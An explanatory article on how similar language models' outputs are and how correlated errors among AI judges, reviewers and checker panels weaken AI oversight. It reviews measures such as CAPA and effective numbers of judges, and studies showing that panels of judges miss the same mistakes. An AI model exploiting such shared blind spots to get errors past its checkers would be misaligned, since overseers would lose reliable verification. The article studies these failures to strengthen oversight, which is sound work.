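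The models that stood out did so in different ways. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, so it had no within-prompt variety on those questions but added to the variety between models. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the most unusual answers, scoring 5.3 bits, where each extra bit means that a model's answers are half as likely among the other models. Its score fell by 2 bits when Parikh had it always choose the most likely token. Much of Phi-4's distinctiveness therefore came from sampling a wide range of answers rather than from an unusual first choice.

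The census is the clearest evidence that models share default answers, and that they share them more than people do. But it covers a very narrow task. It does no harm if every chatbot names the same tree, and a shared default for trees doesn't prove that models write similar essays or give similar advice.

### What rewording the prompt changes

If a model can already produce the rare answers, a different prompt might bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and its equivalents for the other 11 topics. The first only added the word "creative", and the second asked for something original that avoids clichés. The third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to work out what most language models would say and do something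 else.

They scored the responses with Rao's Q, effective rank and the participation ratio. The participation ratio, the order-2 counterpart of effective rank, divides the square of the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares, so it gives small eigenvalues less weight than effective rank does. The table shows the results for the poet prompt, which had the largest effect overall.

| Score | Within models | Between models | Pooled |
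|---|---|---|---|
| Rao's Q | rises | falls by 3% to 12% | 0.341 → 0.443 |
| Effective rank | 17.4 → 28.9 | 6.5 → 8.1 | 43.7 → 120.2 |
| Participation ratio | 9.3 → 19.2 | rises by 26% | 13.8 → 44.8 |

By all three scores, each model became more varied, and so did the pool. Variety between models rose with all five rewordings when measured by effective rank and the participation ratio, but by Rao's Q it fell with four of them and rose by only 4% with the request for an unexpected domain.

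The scores disagree because the between-model Q, computed here from the rescaled centroids, measures how far apart the centroids' directions are, while the other two measure how many directions the centroids spread across. With the poet prompt, the centroids stayed within the same narrow cone but spread more evenly within it. Part of that change may be noise, since an average of 50 responses is less precise when the responses vary more.

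For the hivemind question, distance matters more than the number of directions. Assuming the models' centroids are about equally long, the published averages also give the multiplicative version, which is the ratio of pooled to within-model variety. In order-2 effective numbers, this ratio was about 1.23 with the original prompt and about 1.2 with the poet prompt. The poet prompt's request for startling imagery made each model less repetitive, but switching to another model added no more variety, in relative terms, than it did with the original prompt.

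It is also unclear how many new ideas the rewordings produced. Claude Fable 5 sorted a sample of the responses by their core idea. With the poet prompt, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could easily be due to chance. But the procedure kept only ideas that occurred at least 10 times in 100 responses, and the share of responses that fitted none of them roughly doubled, from 20% to about 40%. Because rarer ideas were discarded, it is impossible to tell whether these responses contained the new ideas the prompt was meant to produce or odd wordings of old ones.

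A single sentence in the prompt changed the similarity scores substantially, which undermines the argument that only changes in training can reduce homogenization. Longer responses don't explain the added variety, since the poet prompt produced the shortest ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether the metaphors were good, so some of the added variety may have come from worse ones.

### A varied score is not varied content

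Haase and colleagues partitioned the variance in ratings of ideas, not in the ideas themselves, and some of their other results show how much the two can differ.

One of the ten prompts told the models not to use titles or colons when listing uses for a plastic bottle. The average originality score stayed about the same, but the share of ideas that appeared only once in the dataset was 5.9 percentage points lower than with the basic prompt. The responses also contained more than 100 exact duplicates of common suggestions, such as building a miniature greenhouse. Models that normally wrote "title: explanation" could no longer use that format and repeated the same stock phrases instead. Splitting the variance of the originality score would not show this loss of variety.

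Similar originality scores across repeated samples don't necessarily mean that a model repeats its ideas. Repeated sampling explains only 10.6% of the variance in originality, but each response's score is an average over all the ideas in it, and GPT-5.1 often listed more than 150. An average of that many ratings barely changes from one response to the next, even if every idea is new. In fact, 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique strings, while Google's Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs.

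Haase and colleagues also tried a persona, telling the models that they were the most creative person on the planet. The variance between the models' average originality scores tripled, from 0.037 to 0.112, because some models responded with much more original ideas than others did. This is consistent with the finding that the poet prompt left the models no further apart, since originality scores can diverge whether or not the ideas themselves overlap.

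### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and on the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects. Each model answered each prompt once. Patel and colleagues sorted the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, measured the cosine distance between responses from different companies.

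Distances fell on both sets of prompts. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the other prompts, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To prevent companies with many models from dominating, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each group, and the trend was downward every time.

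This consistency shows that the result doesn't depend on which model represents each company, but changes in format or length could still explain it. Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text, so if newer models write longer lists or favor the same layout, the distance could shrink without any change in the ideas. They leave tests of response length and wording to future work. The decline on the more realistic prompts is also small, about 0.013 over three years.

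With one response per model and prompt, the study can't separate alpha from beta either. For embeddings of length 1, the expected distance between responses from two models is

average of the two models' Q + half the squared distance between their centroids

Total diversity can fall because the models' typical answers have become more similar to each other, or because each model has become more repetitive. Patel and colleagues describe the trend as convergence across models, but their data fit both explanations.

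Other evidence on trends is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that same-model similarity was not materially different in the models they tested than in the original study's models. Parikh found that one-word answers became more conformist over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, but that Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models reversed the trend. There was no overall trend across the major companies after allowing for each model's tier, such as flagship or smaller and cheaper.

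Wright and colleagues found that newer models make more varied claims about a topic. This is compatible with Patel and colleagues' result, though it appears to be the opposite, because Wright and colleagues counted how many claims one model makes over 200 prompts, while Patel and colleagues compared single answers from different models. Suppose two old models each give 10 facts about a topic, with none in common. Their successors each give 18 of the same 20 facts, and 16 of those are given by both. Each new model is more informative than the old ones, but consulting a second model now adds only 2 facts instead of 10. At order 0, alpha has risen from 10 to 18 and gamma is still 20, so beta has fallen from 2 to 1.11.

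Nobody has measured both quantities on the same responses over time, so we can only guess whether this is happening. The trends may also differ between creative and factual requests. For example, learning more facts gives a model more material for answers about nuclear weapons, but not necessarily more metaphors for time.

### The missing partition

No published study seems to sort responses into kinds and then split their Hill number into within-prompt, cross-model and between-prompt variety. Schaeffer and colleagues report all three levels for a fixed prompt, but they use embedding scores and publish their labels only for the whole pool. Wright and colleagues calculate Hill numbers for separate models but not for a pool of models, and they have only one response per prompt and setting. Haase and colleagues have the right design of models, prompts and repeated runs, but they split the variance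 of scores rather than a Hill number.

Parikh has published all the transcripts of the census, which could be used for a first attempt. They include eight responses per prompt from nearly every model, and sorting the responses into kinds takes almost no judgment. Alpha and model beta would be easy to calculate for each category, but prompt beta would be uninformative because trees and cheeses have no names in common. Eight responses per model are plenty for trees, since more responses would reveal few new ones. For "Pick a word", eight responses would make the models look more distinct than they are, so the result would mean little without a shuffled baseline.

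## Shared errors and why they weaken oversight

Requests for a metaphor, a tree name or a use for a plastic bottle have no single right answer, so when answers are similar, the only loss is variety. A checker's verdict, however, can be wrong, and a second checker helps only if it catches mistakes the first one missed.

AI models already check a lot of work. A judge model marks another model's answer as right or wrong, or picks the better of two answers. A reviewer model looks for bugs in code. A panel takes the majority verdict of several judges. Some of these verdicts decide whether work is released or how a model scores on a test, while others become training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI oversight" for both evaluation and training by other models.

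In an explainer on systems of AI agents, Gradient Institute (2026) warns that when several agents check a piece of work and all approve it, a human operator will take their agreement as a sign of reliability, and that a weakness they all share produces the same agreement.

### Two checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the bugs in a body of code. To measure how far their misses coincide, score each checker 1 for every bug it misses and 0 for every bug it catches, and calculate the correlation *r* between the two lists. If both checkers have an error rate of *p*, then

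both wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If the checkers' misses are independent, *r* is 0 and 1% of the bugs get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the share that gets past both rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Out of 100 bugs, the first checker misses 10. An independent second checker would catch nine of those on average, while the correlated one would catch only four or five.

Raw agreement between checkers is a poor measure of shared errors. Two independent checkers that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items, nearly always because both are right. We want checkers to agree on correct answers, so a useful measure has to focus on their mistakes.

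### From two checkers to a panel

The usual summary for a larger panel is an effective number of checkers. It shares its name with the effective number of kinds but comes from a different calculation. Let *v* be the variance of one checker's errors over the items, and *r* the average correlation between pairs of checkers. If all *n* checkers have the same error rate, the variance of the panel's average error is

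(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A panel of *m* independent checkers would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of checkers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine checkers with a correlation of *r* = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) points out that this equivalent number levels off at 1/*r* as more checkers are added, so even 900 such checkers would be equivalent to just under 2.

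The formula describes averaging and assumes equal error rates and equal weights. Using it to predict how a smaller or larger panel would perform also requires all pairs to be about equally correlated. But most panels take a majority vote, and pairwise correlations do not determine how often the majority is wrong. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, notes that calculating this for three voters also requires the chance that all three are right.

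The gap can be large. Suppose three checkers are each wrong on 10% of items, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Any two are then both wrong on 5.5% of items. If all three are wrong together on those items, the majority is wrong 5.5% of the time. But the same correlations also hold if all three are wrong together on only 1% of items and each pair is wrong without the third on another 4.5%. The majority is then wrong 14.5% of the time, more often than a single checker. With three independent checkers, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

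### CAPA

Goel and colleagues defined chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to measure how similar models' answers to multiple-choice questions are. It adjusts for the models' accuracy and takes into account which wrong answers they give.

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and add up the products over the options. This is the chance that one answer drawn from each model would match. Its average over all questions is the observed agreement.
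2. Work out how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a* and *b*, and each question has *k* options, the expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1). The second term assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options.
3. Calculate CAPA = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would, 1 for models that always agree with full confidence, and negative for models that agree less than chance predicts.

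Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence, and both are wrong on the same 10% of questions. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. An older measure, error consistency, makes a similar adjustment but records only whether each answer is right or wrong.

| On the questions both get wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
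| They choose the same wrong option | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| They choose different wrong options | 0.38 | 0.13 |

A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way, so the two measures give the same value when the models answer with full confidence. If the models also have equal error rates, that value is the correlation *r*.

### Judges favor models that share their mistakes

Developers know that a model tends to rate its own answers highly, so they usually use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, that also make sense without the answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text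 answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because the judges were fairly capable and better models tend to resemble them more. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

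The researchers call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but the judges may have no such preference. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct whichever model wrote it, so models that share its mistakes get higher scores. Either way, oversight is weaker because the judge is most likely to miss the errors it would have made.

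Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* when they used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

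### Learning from a different supervisor

The second half of AI oversight is training. In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples. A larger model trains on those new labels, including the mistakes, and often ends up better than the small model that supervised it. Goel and colleagues tested this method on 15 language tasks, with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion.

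| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to the supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. So most of the original correlation reflects the accuracy gap, and a smaller part reflects how different the two models were.

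To find out what students had learned from their supervisor, the researchers looked at test items that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. The supervisor's students got 42.2% of these items right, which suggests that they learned something new from the supervisor. Some of those answers may be lucky, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on how many of these items they learned to answer. If a supervisor and its student fail on exactly the same items, the student can't learn anything of this kind from the supervisor.

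Goel and colleagues state that their results show correlation, not causation. Nobody has a way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its capability.

### Better models share more mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using a much larger set of models. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

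Random picking is an easy baseline to beat because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, and people fall for the same ones. Unrelated prompts were a similarly easy baseline for the hivemind claim. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong together, and for a yes-or-no verdict it is always 100% because only one wrong answer is possible. It is more informative about which models share errors than about how much danger the sharing creates.

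Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points more often on HELM. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where the regression predicts 13.5 points more agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Using a checker from another company therefore gives limited protection if both companies' models are accurate.

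Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. The trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions, and it seemed to hold even for models with an unusual architecture. All the models predate February 2025, and all the questions were multiple choice.

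In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Three judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight judges were less accurate, at 66%, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20.

### When every model rejects the same person

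Shared errors also matter when organizations make decisions separately. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use models to rank 60 real resumes and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit for the job, so not all of the 20% is error.

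Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested the idea more broadly, with 50 models, four versions of the prompt and six prediction tasks. They compared two accounts of AI decisions, one in which all models behave like a single model and one in which equally accurate models give the same person very different results. They found some support for each. The models were similar, but few people were rejected by every model, and even a single model's results varied somewhat when the prompt changed.

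This is reassuring for an applicant, who needs only one firm to say yes, but less so for a panel of checkers. If 49 of 50 models approve faulty code, the failure is not universal, but a majority vote will still release the code. The one dissenting model helps only if somebody acts on its objection alone.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Several groups have applied the effective-number formula to panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models questions from the same source. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined models and prompts into 21 judges to label products in online shops.

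| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 judges | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Kohli, choosing the better response | 9 judges | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues, sentence pairs and similar tasks | 32 judges | 0.43 to 0.49 (implied) | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
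| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The figures are very low and consistent across panels of very different sizes. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if the judges were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Drawing the panel from several companies helped only a little in Kohli's data, where judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44 and judges from different families 0.39. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. *SynthAVE* found a bigger difference (0.53 against 0.34). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation in Kohli's test from 0.39 to 0.46.

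Polling the same model repeatedly is an even weaker check, because its answers to a given prompt have little variety. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on one benchmark. For the smallest of these models, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Panels only sometimes beat their best member. Kohli's panel scored 0.2 points higher than the best judge on one dataset and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored 0.06 points higher than the best single judge. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every member. These comparisons somewhat understate the value of panels, because a developer without an answer key would not know which judge was best.

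Low effective numbers also make test results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether judges preferred one set of responses to another. The result was significant in 79% of their resampled comparisons when they treated all ten votes on each pair of responses as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

The effective number depends on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues also measured how well their 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item, which matters when people reasonably disagree. By that standard, the panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

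### Hard items, faulty labels and bad luck

Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no flaw, because some problems are harder than others for all of them. Suppose every checker catches the easiest 80% of bugs and has a 50% chance of missing each of the rest, independently of the other checkers. Each checker then misses 10% of all bugs, and any two both miss 5%, so the correlation between their errors is 0.44.

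In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards with a model from educational testing that gives each question its own difficulty, then measured the remaining correlation. (Garg also co-wrote the Kim paper.) After this adjustment, most of the excess agreement found with the methods of Kim and Goel disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

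Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models are independent, because their method has to infer how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, a question that all of them got wrong counted as hard, and the models seemed unrelated. As they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. So if all existing models shared a blind spot, this analysis would count it as difficulty. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

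Human labels offer a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, and this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups. But items that people disagree about are not necessarily hard for models. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the small models' errors, and the correlation among leading models hardly changed. This check is also weak, because the small models' errors poorly predicted which items the leading models would get wrong (a correlation of 0.07).

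Faulty labels are another possible cause, and they matter more when judges are accurate. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose judges err independently on 4% of items and 4% of the labels are wrong. The judges will appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.46, though their true correlation is zero. These figures are close to the 92% accuracy and 0.56 correlation of the three leading judges. Hossain and colleagues tested for label noise with their ten small judges and found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation. But those judges make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels would have little effect on it.

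Forecasts have a similar problem, which a better answer key would not fix. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 real-world questions. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and then doesn't, every ideal forecaster is off by 0.7 in the same direction. In the trading study, three models from different companies had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters, but much of that correlation may have come from the unpredictability of the market.

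The raw rate at which two checkers both fail is enough to estimate how many bugs will get past them, since a bug missed because it was hard does as much damage as any other. Deciding whether to replace one of the checkers requires knowing why both fail, because a model from another company will not help with items that defeat every model, and no model can fix a faulty label.

### Accuracy or independence?

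A more independent checker is often weaker, and whether it is worth adding depends on how the verdicts are combined. The checker in the earlier example misses 10% of bugs. If an alarm from either checker is enough to stop the code, adding a second checker that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% of bugs undetected. Adding an independent checker that misses 40% leaves only 4%. The independent checker leaves fewer bugs undetected than the correlated one as long as it misses fewer than 55% of them, but a weak checker may raise false alarms constantly.

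Under a majority vote, adding independent but less accurate checkers can increase errors. If a checker with a 10% error rate votes alongside two independent checkers with error rates of 40% each, the majority is wrong 20.8% of the time, about twice as often as the most accurate checker alone.

Results from real panels are mixed, which is consistent with this arithmetic. Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. On general questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different companies. On safety questions, where the leading judges had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three. Each difference amounts to about ten items or fewer. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms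 found the best applicants by using the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models.

Independence and accuracy can also improve together. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members. In all eight cases, some replacement raised both the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and its effective size, by 25% to 56%. The added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, and the removed judges ranked between first and sixth. The researchers chose among thousands of possible panels using the same items on which they scored them, so the accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated.

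## Whether diversity scores detect shared errors

A developer can't measure how often two checkers fail together without knowing which of their verdicts are wrong, and most of the work that AI models check has no answer key. But the checkers' text is always available. If a diversity score computed from that text could predict which models make the same mistakes, developers could build better panels without labeling anything.

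### Two pairs of reviewers

Suppose two pairs of AI reviewers examine the same 100 programs. Each program has one bug, and each reviewer misses 10 bugs. In the mixed-style pair, one reviewer writes terse notes and the other writes long, polite essays, but both miss the same 10 bugs. In the same-style pair, both reviewers fill in one template with nearly the same phrases, but they never miss the same bug. Suppose also that the average cosine similarity between a pair's two reviews of the same program is 0.60 for the mixed-style pair and 0.95 for the same-style pair.

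| Measure | Mixed style, same misses | Same style, different misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Vendi score, order 1 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
| Model beta, comments sorted by phrasing | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between misses | 1 | −0.11 |
| Bugs that get past both reviewers | 10 | 0 |

The mixed-style pair is more diverse by all three text measures. A developer who relied on these measures would choose it, even though it lets 10 bugs through and the other pair lets none through.

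The same-style reviewers disagree about 20 programs, but the disagreement hardly affects their cosine similarity, because a review that reports a bug and one that reports none can share most of their words. The contradictory statements about Claude Shannon had high cosine similarity for the same reason.

Something close to the mixed-style case occurs in real software. In N-version programming, engineers run several independently written versions of a program and take the majority output, hoping that the versions won't fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic experiment on this method with 48 programs written by AI agents. The programs came from different agent systems, models and programming languages, yet many failed on the same inputs, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A single program failed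 387 out of a million random tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131. Voting therefore removed about two-thirds of the failures, but if the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed less than once in a million tests.

Research on the syntactic and semantic variety of AI-written code does not show whether the programs fail independently, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) and *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026).

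Different types of judges can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of specialized decision models and general language models were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Missed bugs as species

The ecological partition can describe failures instead of text, because researchers choose what counts as a species. Each reviewer is a plot, and each missed item is a species. If two reviewers miss the same two items, alpha and gamma are both 2, and beta is 1. If they each miss two items but have no missed items in common, alpha is still 2, but gamma is 4 and beta is 2.

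This beta depends on the error rate as well as on the overlap. If two reviewers miss items independently and each misses 5 out of 100, they share 0.25 misses on average. Between them they miss 9.75 different items, so order-0 beta is 9.75/5 = 1.95. If each misses 50, they share 25 and miss 75 different items between them, so beta is 1.5. The reviewers are independent in both examples, but the less accurate pair looks more alike. For an error rate of *p*, the expected beta is 2 − *p*. Raising the order does not remove this dependence, since order 2 gives about 1.90 and 1.33.

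Comparing the observed beta with this baseline removes the effect of the error rate:

(2 − *p* − beta) / (1 − *p*)

For two reviewers with equal error rates, the result equals the correlation between their misses, so the corrected partition adds nothing to that simpler measure.

With three or more checkers, beta can mislead. In the earlier example, three checkers had 10% error rates and pairwise correlations of 0.5. If all three miss the same 5.5% of bugs, then 19% of bugs are missed by at least one checker, and beta is 1.9. If all three miss only 1% together and the rest of the overlap is in pairs, then 14.5% are missed by at least one, and beta is 1.45. The panel with the higher beta does better under a majority vote. But if one alarm is enough to stop a release, it does much worse, because 5.5% of bugs go undetected instead of 1%.

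When one reviewer's warning is enough, it makes more sense to treat the bugs that reviewers *find* as the species. Gamma is then the number of bugs that at least one reviewer finds, and the whole panel misses the rest.

Either version needs a rule for when two failures are the same, and repairing the panel requires knowing why the reviewers missed a bug. A shared wrong answer is usually a good hint of a shared misunderstanding, but it does not prove one. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generated several plausible lines of student reasoning that led to the same wrong answer on a math word problem. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a judge model compare failed solutions to 127 math problems. Solutions with the same wrong answer tended to share a root error more often than those with different wrong answers. Sorting failures by type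 can also reveal a shared bias. In Kohli's panel, choosing "contradiction" too readily accounted for 51% of the confusions on items that all nine judges got wrong, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions.

### From wording to ideas

A text score could still be a useful rough predictor of shared errors if differences in wording correlated with differences in ideas, and differences in ideas with differences in errors. Researchers have studied the first link for longer than the second.

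Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, distinguished variety of form from variety of content. They asked crowd workers to write sets of responses to a prompt, some with high variety of content and some with low, but all with varied wording. For example, five differently worded replies to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" might all mean "not much". Scores based on word overlap were poor at distinguishing the two types of set. Embedding-based scores did better, and human raters did best.

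The word-based scores did track the sampling temperature closely, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. The models they used are very old now, but if this is still true, rerunning a reviewer at a higher temperature will mostly produce the same opinion in new words.

Embeddings also did better than word overlap for this purpose in later tests. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested 12 measures on sets of sentences that had to use given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". Word-based measures gave high scores even to sentences with randomly shuffled words. Embedding-based measures, including a version of the Vendi score, agreed more reliably with ratings from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was an imperfect standard, matching human judgments only 80.6% of the time on a sample of 70 comparisons.

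In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) used Tevet and Berant's data to test a diversity measure based on how well a language model can predict each response after reading the others. On the test where it did best, a single cut-off separated sets with high and low content diversity with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for an embedding measure. They found a flaw in part of the data, where the low-diversity sets paraphrase one dramatic ending that is more surprising than a typical response. They also acknowledge that a set of responses can be diverse by their measure and still "fail uniformly".

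In these tests, people or models had built the sets to differ. Judging individual pairs of ordinary responses is harder. Schaeffer and colleagues used AI labels for 15 prompts to check how well cosine similarity predicted whether two responses shared an idea. The median AUC was 0.727, so a pair with the same idea had a higher cosine than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cite a classifier trained on human judgments that reached 0.81.

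Cosine similarity carries some information about ideas, but too little to tell whether two particular reviews raise the same objection. Averaging over many responses reduces the noise but doesn't remove systematic effects, such as those of a shared template.

### Variety among answers that work

A diversity score can also be high because the answers are bad. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose measuring effective semantic diversity, which counts only the variety among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Their main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs were of the same kind if they gave identical outputs on all the inputs, even if their code looked different. The score is the number of distinct valid kinds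 divided by the number of programs generated.

This changed the ranking of models. A base model (one without further training to follow instructions) looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran. Models trained on human preferences had higher effective diversity because they produced many more valid programs, even though those programs were less varied than the valid programs of other models.

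Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise version, which counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that produces the same working program half the time and broken ones the other half therefore scores about 0.5. The simple count of distinct valid kinds avoids this problem.

Sorting programs into kinds by what they do is useful for oversight. The same approach applied to reviewers would count the real flaws each one identifies and ignore phrasing and false alarms. But programs that behave differently don't necessarily fail independently. The study could not show whether varied programs make different mistakes, because its programming tasks had no correct answers.

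### Does different text predict different mistakes?

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Tieman and Markou, is one direct test. They measured how differently 38 models answered 100 open-ended prompts, and how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. They corrected the rate of shared wrong answers for the models' error rates and for how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. They then calculated rank correlations between text differences and the corrected rate, holding accuracy fixed. A negative correlation means that pairs of models whose text differs more tend to share fewer wrong answers.

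| Text measure | Average correlation with shared wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Embedding distance, MiniLM | −0.019 |
| Embedding distance, OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | −0.093 |
| Embedding distance, Qwen3 | −0.106 |
| Compression-based measure | −0.148 |

The first correlation is indistinguishable from zero, and the other two embedding results are very weak. A correlation of −0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in ranks. The link was somewhat stronger, between −0.17 and −0.22, after the researchers removed each model's general tendency to differ from others and to share errors with them.

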